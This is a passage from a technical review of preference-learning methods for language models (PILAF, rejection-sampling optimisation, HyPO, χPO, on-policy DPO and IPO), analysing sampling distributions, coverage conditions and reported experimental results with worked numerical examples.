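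Feng and colleagues also give a statistical argument. A comparison is most informative about the reward gap when its result is least predictable, and T-PILAF offsets this exactly by sampling predictable pairs more often. Near the optimum, this makes the estimate most precise in the parameter directions where errors reduce J most. With n comparisons and d parameters, J then falls short of its optimum by an amount of order d/n. This result holds asymptotically, for n much larger than d, but language models have billions of parameters and preference datasets seldom have more than a few million pairs.

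The practical version, PILAF, makes two approximations. It replaces Z⁺ and Z⁻ with 1, so it draws a tilted pair half the time, and it applies the tilts token by token. If h_θ and h_ref are the two models' logits for the next token, π⁺ uses (1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref and π⁻ uses (1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref. Feng and colleagues justify the first approximation on the grounds that β is small. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Z⁺Z⁻ is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when every response has the same implicit reward. PILAF therefore uses too few tilted pairs once the policy differs from the reference, and the shortfall grows with the spread of implicit rewards.

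### How PILAF performed

Feng and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on 161,000 prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model instead of human labellers, and during training it provided only a preference between two responses. They kept β at 0.1 throughout. In the iterative setting, they generated and labelled a new pair for every prompt, then trained on the whole set. In the online setting, they generated and labelled new pairs at every update.

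The experiments compared PILAF with three other sampling methods. Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the current policy. Best-of-8 draws eight and sends the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward to the labeller. Hybrid sampling draws one response from the policy and one from the reference, and uses a modified loss. Within each setting, all four methods started from the same partly trained model.

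| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(For hybrid sampling online, the paper prints a J of −8.96. Its own reward and KL figures give −8.07, which the table uses. The ranking is the same.)

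PILAF has the highest J in both settings. Online, it reaches nearly the same reward as vanilla sampling, and most of its advantage comes from a smaller KL divergence. In a further experiment, online training started from a model that had overfitted a fixed off-policy dataset, and PILAF finished with a J of −6.19, against −7.93 for vanilla sampling and −7.28 for best-of-8. This fits the theory, since the tilts have most effect when the policy is far from the reference.

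The PILAF paper claims a saving of over 40% in annotation and computation for iterative training, based on PILAF reaching the other samplers' final reward with about 40% less training. But in that setting the team labelled each iteration's pairs before training on them, so stopping early would have saved updates but not labels. A run with fewer prompts might save labels too, but this experiment didn't test that. PILAF also needs more computation to generate its pairs, because sampling from a tilted policy requires running the reference model alongside the current one. The paper gives the average as three forward passes per pair instead of two.

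The evidence has other limits. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction. This is a fair test of the theory under its own premises, but it doesn't show how much of the result would hold with human labellers. The paper also gives no results for repeated runs with different random seeds.

### Convergence rates by sampler

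Shi and colleagues had used the same cancellation a few months earlier, but they started from pairs drawn uniformly over all responses, whereas PILAF starts from the policy's own pairs. In their mixed samplers, the tilted pairs weight one response by exp(r) and the other by exp(−r), where r is the true or the implicit reward. The table compares Shi and colleagues' bounds on the largest error in any reward gap after T updates, under the earlier idealised assumptions and with a fixed learning rate.

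| Sampler | Bound | After 1 update | After 3 | After 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mixed, true reward | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.50 | 0.008 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixed, implicit reward | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.61 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, because upper bounds alone could not show that uniform sampling is slower. In a problem with three responses and rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, uniform sampling reduces the largest error no faster than geometrically near the optimum, for any learning rate up to twice the standard one. This is because the logistic curve flattens, so different pairs have different slopes and no single learning rate can remove all the first-order errors in one step. The mixed samplers equalise the slopes, and the right learning rate then leaves only second-order errors.

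The advantage shrinks when gradients are noisy. Both mixed samplers reach an error of at most 14 times the noise scale in about log(1/noise) updates, if the noise scale is below 1/576. The version that uses the implicit reward must also discard some pairs with extreme implicit reward gaps. Shi and colleagues prove no such guarantee for uniform sampling, but they also don't prove that it does worse under noise.

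Sampling uniformly from all possible strings would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so the practical method samples from a distribution concentrated on plausible responses. Shi and colleagues classify sampling from the reference and sampling from the current policy as two versions of the uniform sampler. This classification is an analogy, because the theorems concern a truly uniform distribution and do not establish a rate for either method.

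The team's experiments suggest that switching from reference to on-policy sampling matters more than adding the tilts. They trained models for three rounds on two prompt sets and used a reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. On the Safe-RLHF prompts, the final model's responses beat the reference model's 73.3% of the time when training pairs came from the reference model, 78.3% with on-policy pairs and 80.7% with the mixed sampler. The paper's headline gain over vanilla DPO is 7.4 points, but 5.0 of those come from sampling on-policy. On the other prompt set the figures were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, and the final 0.9-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation across three seeds.

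### Does estimating the optimal policy require samples from it?

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim about sampling. According to its abstract, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy "requires labeled preference pairs sampled from that policy". The paper treats learning π* as density estimation, in which the samples should come from the density being estimated.

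That would be right if the learner saw only responses and had to infer the policy from how often each one occurred. Supervised fine-tuning works this way. In preference learning, the information about π* is in the labels. The log-likelihood of a pair and its label splits into two parts:

$$\log \mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)+\log p_\theta(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

If the dataset is fixed, the first part does not contain θ, so maximising the likelihood only requires maximising the second part. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that part depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the policy, not on how the pair was chosen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge later in the same paper that the formula does not depend on the distribution of the two responses.

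A lemma from Feng and colleagues shows that, for any sampling distribution μ, the DPO estimate is asymptotically normal around the true parameters, provided that regularity conditions hold, the policy class contains π*, and the estimate converges. Its covariance is at most a constant times the inverse of an information matrix. To form this matrix, each pair's label variance is multiplied by the outer product of the difference between the two responses' reward gradients, and the results are averaged over pairs from μ. The matrix must be invertible, so the pairs must together determine every parameter. The lemma does not require sampling from π*, but the choice of μ affects the estimate's variance. The most useful pairs are close in quality but different enough to affect different parameters.

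Samples from π* can even be a poor choice. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, π* gives C a probability of 0.97. Two independent draws are then the same response about 95% of the time, and comparing them provides no information. Identical pairs become more common as β decreases.

The claim is stronger when the data or the policy class is limited. Shi and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall in J is at most its average reward-gap error over pairs with one response from π* and one from the policy itself. Errors on responses that neither distribution produces don't affect this bound, so if training can't get every pair right, it should concentrate on responses that are likely under π* or the current policy. In the example with β = 1, about 498 of every 1,000 pairs from π* compare C with another response, versus 39 from the skewed μ and 444 from uniform sampling. The benefit therefore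 comes from including C often enough, which doesn't require sampling from π*.

### Rejection-sampled pairs

Liu and colleagues' method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), estimates π* and draws pairs from the estimate.

1. Train a reward model on the human preference pairs.
2. Sample 64 candidate responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned policy.
3. Accept each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates, until there are eight.
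4. Form pairs from the eight, label them with the reward model and train with the DPO loss or a variant.

In the example with β = 1, step 3 always accepts C, accepts B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time. If the draws from the reference are independent, the accepted responses follow π*, which is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Step 3 accepts everything when β is very large and keeps only the top-scoring candidates when β is near zero. Lambert describes the more common procedure, also called rejection sampling, which scores candidates with a reward model and fine-tunes on the best. RSO generalises the selection step, but it can't select a response that is missing from the 64 candidates.

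The experiments used a policy with 770 million parameters and compared three sources of pairs for the DPO loss: the original human-labelled dataset, samples from the fine-tuned policy, and RSO samples. The reward model labelled the last two. A larger language model compared each policy's responses with the fine-tuning targets, and human raters chose the best of the three policies' responses or declared a tie.

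| Source of pairs | Summaries: model judge | Summaries: humans | Dialogue: model judge | Dialogue: humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-labelled dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned policy | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO is best in every column, but the comparison with the human-labelled dataset can't isolate the effect of the sampling distribution, because the labeller changes too. In dialogue, sampling pairs from the fine-tuned policy and labelling them with the reward model already gives 15.6 of RSO's 17-point gain by the model judge. The last two rows are a cleaner test because they share a labeller. Between them, RSO sampling adds 2.8 and 1.4 points by the model judge, and much more by the human raters.

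So the sampling distribution made a difference, but the details do not support the claim that the pairs must come from the policy being estimated. RSO selected its samples with β = 0.5 but used 0.05 in the loss, so the samples came from a distribution much closer to the reference than the loss's target distribution was. On the summarisation task, Liu and colleagues also tried selecting samples with β = 0, 0.05 and 5. If the claim were right, the matching value, 0.05, should have given the best win rate, but 0.5 did, as judged by the reward model. One plausible reason is that a small β favours the samples the reward model scores highest, and that model agreed with human preferences only 73% of the time on held-out summaries.

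Another result supports this. Liu and colleagues paired all 64 samples from the fine-tuned policy in a knockout tournament, so that high-scoring responses appeared in more comparisons. The model judge rated the resulting policy's summaries better than the fine-tuning targets 71.1% of the time, almost as often as with RSO, even though the tournament used no rejection sampling.

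## Coverage: which responses the pairs must represent

Preference pairs must carry enough information about the responses the optimal policy would give, even if the pairs come from another policy. Coverage measures how well a sampling distribution provides this information. The guarantees for DPO and for PPO-style training depend on different coverage conditions, and most of the theory assumes that the reference policy produced both responses in every pair.

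### Three coverage conditions

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of training using the ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x). A ratio of 100 means the policy gives a response 100 times as often as the sampling distribution does. Each condition below limits the largest ratio over all prompts and responses, but for a different set of policies. The last column gives the limit in the earlier three-response example, with β = 1 and pairs drawn from the reference distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

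| Condition | Policies whose ratios must be bounded | Largest ratio in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global coverage | Every policy | 5 |
| Local (KL-ball) coverage | Every policy within a given reverse KL of the reference (here 0.32, the distance of π*) | 2.83 |
| Single-policy coverage | π* alone | 2.65 |

Global coverage is the strongest condition. It must cover even a policy that always gives C, whose ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. Global coverage implies local coverage, which implies single-policy coverage if π* lies inside the KL ball. Under the skewed μ of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the single-policy ratio rises to about 26 and the global ratio to 50.

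The 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had more than 10^112 possible values, so the rarest had a reference probability below 10^−112 and the global ratio exceeded 10^112. Considering only policies within a KL ball helps little. A policy that moves 0.4% of its probability onto a response with reference probability 10^−112 has a reverse KL of only about 1, yet the ratio for that response is 4 × 10^109. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL still permits exponentially large ratios, and they assume that the local limit is reasonably small.

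### What a rare response is worth

Low coverage matters more because the exponential weighting in π* can make a rare response common. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 0.001, and its reward exceeds that of every other response by 7β. Since exp(7) is about 1,097, the odds of this response rise from 1:999 to about 1.1:1, and π* gives it a probability of 52%. Yet it will appear only about twice among the 2,000 responses in a dataset of 1,000 pairs. If β is 0.1, the reward gap is 0.7 and labellers would prefer the rare response in only 67% of comparisons, so two comparisons can hardly distinguish it from the rest.

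The policy can underrate or overrate the rare response, and either mistake leaves J below its maximum by β times the policy's reverse KL from π*. If the response is good but the policy never gives it, and is otherwise unchanged from the reference, the loss is 0.74β. If the response is no better than the others, π* equals the reference, and a policy that gives the response 52% probability loses 2.92β, about four times as much.

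### How DPO can favour an uncovered response

Song and colleagues construct a case of overrating in which the implicit reward is almost exactly right on every response that the reference can produce. There are three responses, and the reference gives the third a probability of zero, so π* does too. Now take a policy whose implicit reward, after adding back the constant β log Z, is too low by the same small amount e on both covered responses. Each of them then has exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the third response receives everything left over:

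$$\pi(y_3)=1-\exp(-e/\beta)$$

With β = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the uncovered third response gets about 9.5% of the probability. Here e is the error in the reward; the theorem uses the mean squared error, which is 0.0001. Halving β raises the third response's probability to 18%. Because the reference assigns that response zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite and J is minus infinity.

This leak does not affect the DPO loss. Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, so their difference is correct, and the loss would be the same whether the third response had 50% of the probability or none. Song and colleagues add the requirement that the absolute rewards be nearly right, to show that DPO has no guarantee even then. They also keep the true reward bounded, whereas earlier counterexamples relied on deterministic preferences and arbitrarily large errors.

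With a softmax output, the reference probability is never exactly zero, so the drop in J is finite. If π* gives the third response a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, a 9.5% leak lowers J by 0.10. If that probability is 10^−20, J falls by 0.41. Coverage failures in language models therefore vary in severity, and the drop in J grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity.

In an example in the appendix to the same paper, every response has a nonzero probability. All responses are equally good and β is 1, but the implicit reward is 10 too high for a response with a reference probability of one in 10,000. Because the reference so rarely produces that response, the error adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error over reference responses, yet the policy gives the response a probability of 69%.

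The more serious objection is that these examples show only which policies the accuracy condition permits, not that training would reach them. If a policy has one logit per response, an update on a pair raises one logit, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged. When the reference gives the two covered responses about half each, normalisation then makes the third response less likely. Even if the reference splits them 10% to 90%, the third response's probability can grow by at most two thirds. If that probability starts at one in a million, gradient descent on such a policy would never raise it to 9.5%.

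Song and colleagues saw the average probability of unseen responses increase in a simulation with 500 independent responses, half of which appeared in the 10,000 training pairs. By the same argument, this average should decrease if the reference is uniform and training uses plain gradient steps. So the increase probably depends on the choice of optimiser or reference rather than on the DPO loss alone. In a neural network, all responses share parameters, so an update on one pair can raise or lower the probability of any other response.

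### Why bounded rewards help PPO

Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO. The proof uses the same bound on the shortfall in J as Shi and colleagues, the average reward-gap error on pairs with one response from π* and one from the policy. The data control the error on pairs from the reference instead. Moving from one average to the other multiplies the squared error by at most the coverage limit once for each response, and taking the square root leaves

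$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RL}})\le O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Here ε is the mean squared reward error on responses from the reference. If √ε is 0.01, a coverage constant of 100 allows a shortfall of order 1. The second bound applies to a policy that maximises J under a separately trained reward model, which is the goal of PPO. It is never worse than the first, because the local coverage constant is never larger than the global one.

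The difference comes from an assumption that the reward model's output lies between −R′ and R′. The best policy for such a model has a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β from the reference, so coverage matters only for policies within that limit. Song and colleagues concede that an unbounded reward model could lead PPO to the uncovered response too, but they defend the assumption by noting that clipping and normalising rewards is standard practice. DPO has no such limit, since its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), can become very large when π_ref is tiny.

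Bounded rewards also restrict the probability ratio directly, so no response can become more than exp(2R′/β) times as likely as under the reference. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 5 × 10^8, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee but tiny compared with the 10^109 that a KL ball allows. The assumption doesn't help in the three-response example, where R′ = 2 and β = 1 give a ball of radius 4. That ball includes every possible policy, so the local and global constants are both 5.

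Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof assumes that both rewards can represent the same functions. Limiting only one of them breaks this assumption, so the separation does not contradict the proof. Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same local guarantee if it were restricted to policies with a reverse KL below 2R′/β, but enforcing this KL limit requires sampling from the policy.

### HyPO: offline preferences with an online penalty

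Song and colleagues derive hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) from this analysis, an algorithm that replaces the strict limit with a second penalty. Each update has three steps.

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy and compute the log ratio of policy to reference probability for each. Nobody labels these responses, and no reward model scores them.
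3. Add λ times an estimate of the reverse KL to the loss, and update the policy. This lowers the probability of sampled responses that have become much more likely than under the reference.

The online samples can therefore reveal that the policy has drifted to unfamiliar responses, though not whether those responses are any good.

The team trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, for one pass over about 93,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 judged 600 of the resulting summaries. The figures are means over three random seeds.

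| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL is large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, because the standard deviations for the smaller one are about 2.5 points. When the team trained the 2.8B model for five passes instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO did. Both methods used a β of 0.05, so these runs don't show whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well.

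For general chat, the team trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses to instructions. The length-controlled win rate was 30.7% with HyPO, 28.4% with DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. HyPO also included a penalty on response length in this experiment, so the difference between HyPO and DPO cannot be attributed to the KL term alone.

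Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO on the same eight processors, although HyPO doesn't need to keep a reward model or a value network in memory. HyPO's win rates on summarisation remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RL, and suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better.

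### Coverage through shared features

The KL values in these experiments also imply probability ratios far from those in the theorems. By Jensen's inequality, a policy with a reverse KL of 69 has an average probability ratio, over its own responses, of at least e^69, or about 10^30. No dataset could cover such a policy at the level of whole responses. GPT-4 still preferred its summaries in 44% of comparisons, so the network must have learned something from the pairs that carried over to responses outside them.

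The three-response example shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy class represents each response by a single feature, equal to 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the reward must be proportional to that feature. Labellers compare only A and B, and their choices imply a reward gap of 1. The gap between B and C must then also be 1, and DPO with β = 1 recovers the full optimum. The probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.18 and that of B from 0.30 to 0.29, while that of C, which never appeared in the data, rises from 0.20 to 0.53.

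When responses have many features, coverage requires the data to vary in every direction of feature space in which candidate policies differ. Song and colleagues prove that a dataset can meet this condition without containing the best response, and that DPO can then make that response more likely while lowering the probability of every response in the data. They also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 training pairs from 50 responses that excluded the best one. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best response, and the average log probability of the preferred training responses fell.

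Therefore, when DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses, as practitioners often observe, it has not necessarily failed. However, the result is an existence proof, and the simulation gave the learner exactly the features that determine the reward. If a real network's features miss something that matters to labellers, the same generalisation can make bad responses more likely.

### Pessimism and the chi-squared penalty

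A learner that cannot rely on its features to generalise can avoid responses that the data cover poorly. In offline reinforcement learning, one way to do this is pessimism, which means rating a policy by the worst reward that is plausible given the data. Pessimism suits the rare-response example, where some errors do more harm than others. It can also replace the requirement of global coverage with single-policy coverage, so that the learned policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to achieve this, even with a bounded reward model.

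Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make the same diagnosis and change the penalty. They measure coverage by an average ratio instead of the largest one:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average is also over prompts. For π*, C^π is 1.75 in the three-response example and 274 in the rare-response one. C^π is the right quantity because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of s on responses from the reference has an average error of at most s√C^π on responses from π. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, C^π is also the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference, so penalising that divergence penalises the policy for producing responses whose reward estimates may be wrong.

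Their algorithm, χPO, keeps the DPO loss but uses a different implicit reward:

$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The algorithm also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair. The new plain-ratio term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can make some probabilities exactly zero, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy.

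For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under this combined penalty makes a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the rare-response example, the new optimum gives the response with the 7β advantage a probability of 0.6% instead of 52%. This protects the policy if the estimated advantage is an error, but loses nearly all of the benefit if the advantage is real.

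Huang and colleagues prove that the number of pairs χPO needs to come within ε of the expected reward of a policy π is proportional to C^π/ε² and also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Earlier results for DPO, proved for simpler policy classes, use the coefficient of the worst-covered candidate policy instead of C^π. The paper also gives an example in which every choice of β makes DPO either exploit errors in the reward or stay too close to the reference.

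The guarantee requires that the Bradley–Terry model hold, that the policy class contain the new optimum, and that optimisation be exact. The best choice of β depends on C^π, which is not known in advance, and the error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5. The theorem also concerns expected reward without the KL penalty, and χPO replaces the optimum of J with a more cautious one. Whether χPO succeeds is therefore a somewhat different question from whether DPO reaches the optimum of J.

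*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps the reverse-KL objective and develops algorithms for offline, online and hybrid data. These algorithms use pessimism and its opposite, optimism, which favours uncertain responses in order to learn about them. According to the paper, practical versions of the algorithms outperformed DPO and RSO.

### Coverage that improves during training

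These results all treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. If the learner can obtain new labels for its own responses, coverage changes with the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse this process in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In their version of on-policy DPO, each round minimises the DPO loss on n newly labelled pairs from the current policy, and the reference is always the original model.

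Their main theorems concern linear softmax policies, in which a vector of d parameters, θ, reweights the reference according to known features of each response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Coverage is again measured in feature space, as the smallest number C such that, in every direction, the variance under π* is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. If r is the distance between the parameter vectors of π* and the sampling policy, then C is at most exp(2r), so coverage improves as the two policies get closer.

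Any method that learns from n offline pairs sampled from the reference has a worst-case error of order at least √(C/n), ignoring the dependence on d, so reaching an error of ε takes about C/ε² pairs. In the worst case, π* is nearly uniform and the reference is chosen to make informative responses rare. If the pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces C.

This bound applies to any method that learns a policy from the dataset, including PPO with a frozen reward model, which gets no new human labels. The advantage that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO therefore comes from new labels on better-chosen responses. Song and colleagues give both methods the same labels, and their separation comes instead from bounded rewards and a penalty measured on the policy's own samples.

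On-policy DPO improves because a smaller error gives better coverage in the next round, which reduces the error further. In each round the squared error bound is proportional to C/n, where C is now the worst coverage of any policy within the current distance r of π*. For example, if C is exp(2r) and the batch size and constants make the next squared distance 0.01 × exp(2r), a bound that starts at 3 falls to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. Under the same formula, a single offline batch with as many pairs as all five rounds together gives a bound of 0.90.

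The batch must be large enough for the first step to help. At a third of the batch size in this example, the first bound would be 3.48, which is larger than the starting distance, so the argument could not begin. If the batch size exceeds a threshold of order C, with C evaluated at the start of training, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The total number of pairs is then roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R is the initial bound on the distance, compared with C/ε² offline. On-policy sampling avoids multiplying C by 1/ε², but C still matters because the first batch comes from the reference and has to contain something informative, so a good response that the reference gives once in a million samples remains a problem.

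The theorem requires π* to belong to the linear class and to vary enough in every feature direction. It also assumes that the labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they don't, the policy converges to whatever preferences the labeller has. Finally, β must be of order 1/R, which amounts to bounded rewards. Otherwise, the required batch grows by a factor exponential in βR.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a suitable fixed distribution can remove the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution designed to minimise the largest uncertainty about any response, and two rounds are enough. They contrast this with the exploration algorithm from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, which needs a number of rounds that grows with d. But computing the designed distribution means solving an optimisation problem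 over the possible responses to every prompt, and their language-model experiments don't include it.

Those experiments compare on-policy DPO with DPO on a fixed dataset, using TL;DR summarisation. In each of five rounds, a Pythia model generated two summaries per prompt and a larger reward model labelled them. The offline run made five passes over the first round's pairs. Over five repetitions, on-policy DPO made significant gains in both win rate and reward score, while the offline run levelled off early and deteriorated after its first pass.

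For general chat, Kim and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a different reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.97% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% |

Offline training provides most of the improvement over the starting model, and three passes over a fixed dataset beat a single on-policy round. On-policy DPO then gained 5.6 points in two more rounds. The two methods scored similarly on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

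In the summarisation experiment, the two methods made the same number of passes, but on-policy DPO used more labels because it received a new set of labelled pairs in every round. The theorem compares methods by the total number of labelled pairs, so a direct test would give the offline run five times as many pairs from the reference. Any remaining difference would then come from where the responses were sampled.

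## Sample adequacy: too few comparisons and responses that were never sampled

A dataset can cover every relevant response and still contain too few comparisons. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed preference is always 0% or 100%, even where labellers would disagree. Fitting these labels perfectly requires an infinite reward gap, and β then no longer determines how far the policy moves from the reference. The DPO loss also constrains only the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in a pair, so training can lower the probability of both and raise the probability of responses that were never sampled.

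### When every observed label agrees

Suppose labellers compare the same two responses n times and choose the first one k times. The DPO loss on those comparisons is lowest when the implicit reward predicts a win rate of k/n, which requires a reward gap of log(k/(n − k)). If the first response wins every time, no finite gap minimises the loss. The loss per comparison is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the second response's probability goes to zero. The gap is β times the change in the policy's log odds, so β affects how fast the policy approaches this limit but not the limit itself.

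Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the true preference is far from unanimous. If labellers prefer the better response 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour it 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten all favour it 11% of the time. Their general proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum excludes such datasets because it assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser.

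Dropping the worse of two responses lowers J by an amount that depends on β. A true preference of 80% for the better response corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39, and the optimum of J multiplies that response's odds by 4^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is 4. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability, the optimum is (0.8, 0.2), and dropping the worse response lowers J by 0.22. With β = 0.1 the factor is 4^10, about a million, so the optimum almost never gives the worse response and dropping it barely lowers J.

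A wrong label does far more damage when β is small. A single comparison favours the worse response 20% of the time, and a policy that fits that wrong label to the limit loses the entire reward gap of 1.39.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses and one logit per response. Their dataset contained each pair once, with labels that ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 updates DPO gave all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. They report a second case in which DPO removes a response that never wins, and they expect this to be more common in real data, where most responses appear once at most. (The dataset printed for that case contains no comparison with the third response, so neither loss would change its logit. It is probably a misprint.)

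A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response. If 1,000 similar pairs have one label each and 800 of the labels favour the same style, a network that can't distinguish the pairs can only fit an 80% preference for that style. Single labels are a problem to the extent that the network can memorise them individually, and repeated passes over the data make this easier.

RLHF starts from the same labels, and fitting them perfectly would also require infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits because researchers regularise it. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still limits the policy in the next stage. DPO skips the separate reward model and loses this protection. This explanation depends on how people train reward models, and so does the assumption of bounded rewards behind the coverage guarantee for PPO.

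### IPO's squared loss

IPO gives every label a finite target. Write h for the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. For each labelled pair, the IPO loss is proportional to

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Once h exceeds 1/(2β), the gradient changes sign and training reduces h. If labellers disagree and the first response in a pair wins a share p of the comparisons, the loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), while DPO's loss is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table compares how much each loss multiplies the winner's odds when β is 0.1 and the two responses appear in no other pair.

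| Observed wins | DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | About 1 million | 20 |
| 3 of 3 | Unlimited | 148 |

With IPO, increasing β keeps the policy closer to the reference even when labels are unanimous. With two possible responses and a uniform reference, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, whereas DPO gives it 1 in both cases. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise credits the quadratic loss with keeping the log ratios close to those of the reference.

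IPO does this by changing the objective. If the true preference is 80% and β is 0.1, the optimum of J multiplies the odds by about a million, but IPO multiplies them by about 20, even with unlimited data. A smaller β would let IPO move further from the reference model, but no single β would match the optimum of J on every pair, because IPO's target is linear in the win rate and DPO's is not.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also objects that IPO limits only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, not the policy's distance from the reference. An example in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own appendix supports this objection. When the pairs contain only two of three responses, IPO, like DPO, leaves the third response's probability undetermined. IPO's finite target therefore corrects the effect of unanimous labels but not of missing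 responses, and Song and colleagues prove that both losses can fail when coverage is partial.

### How the shape of the loss affects the error

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, treat DPO, IPO and several relatives as versions of one problem and bound the error of the resulting policy. Their benchmark is the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, that is π*. When the learned policy's loss is within a small ε of the minimum, the main term in the bound on its forward KL from the benchmark is of order

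$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}}$$

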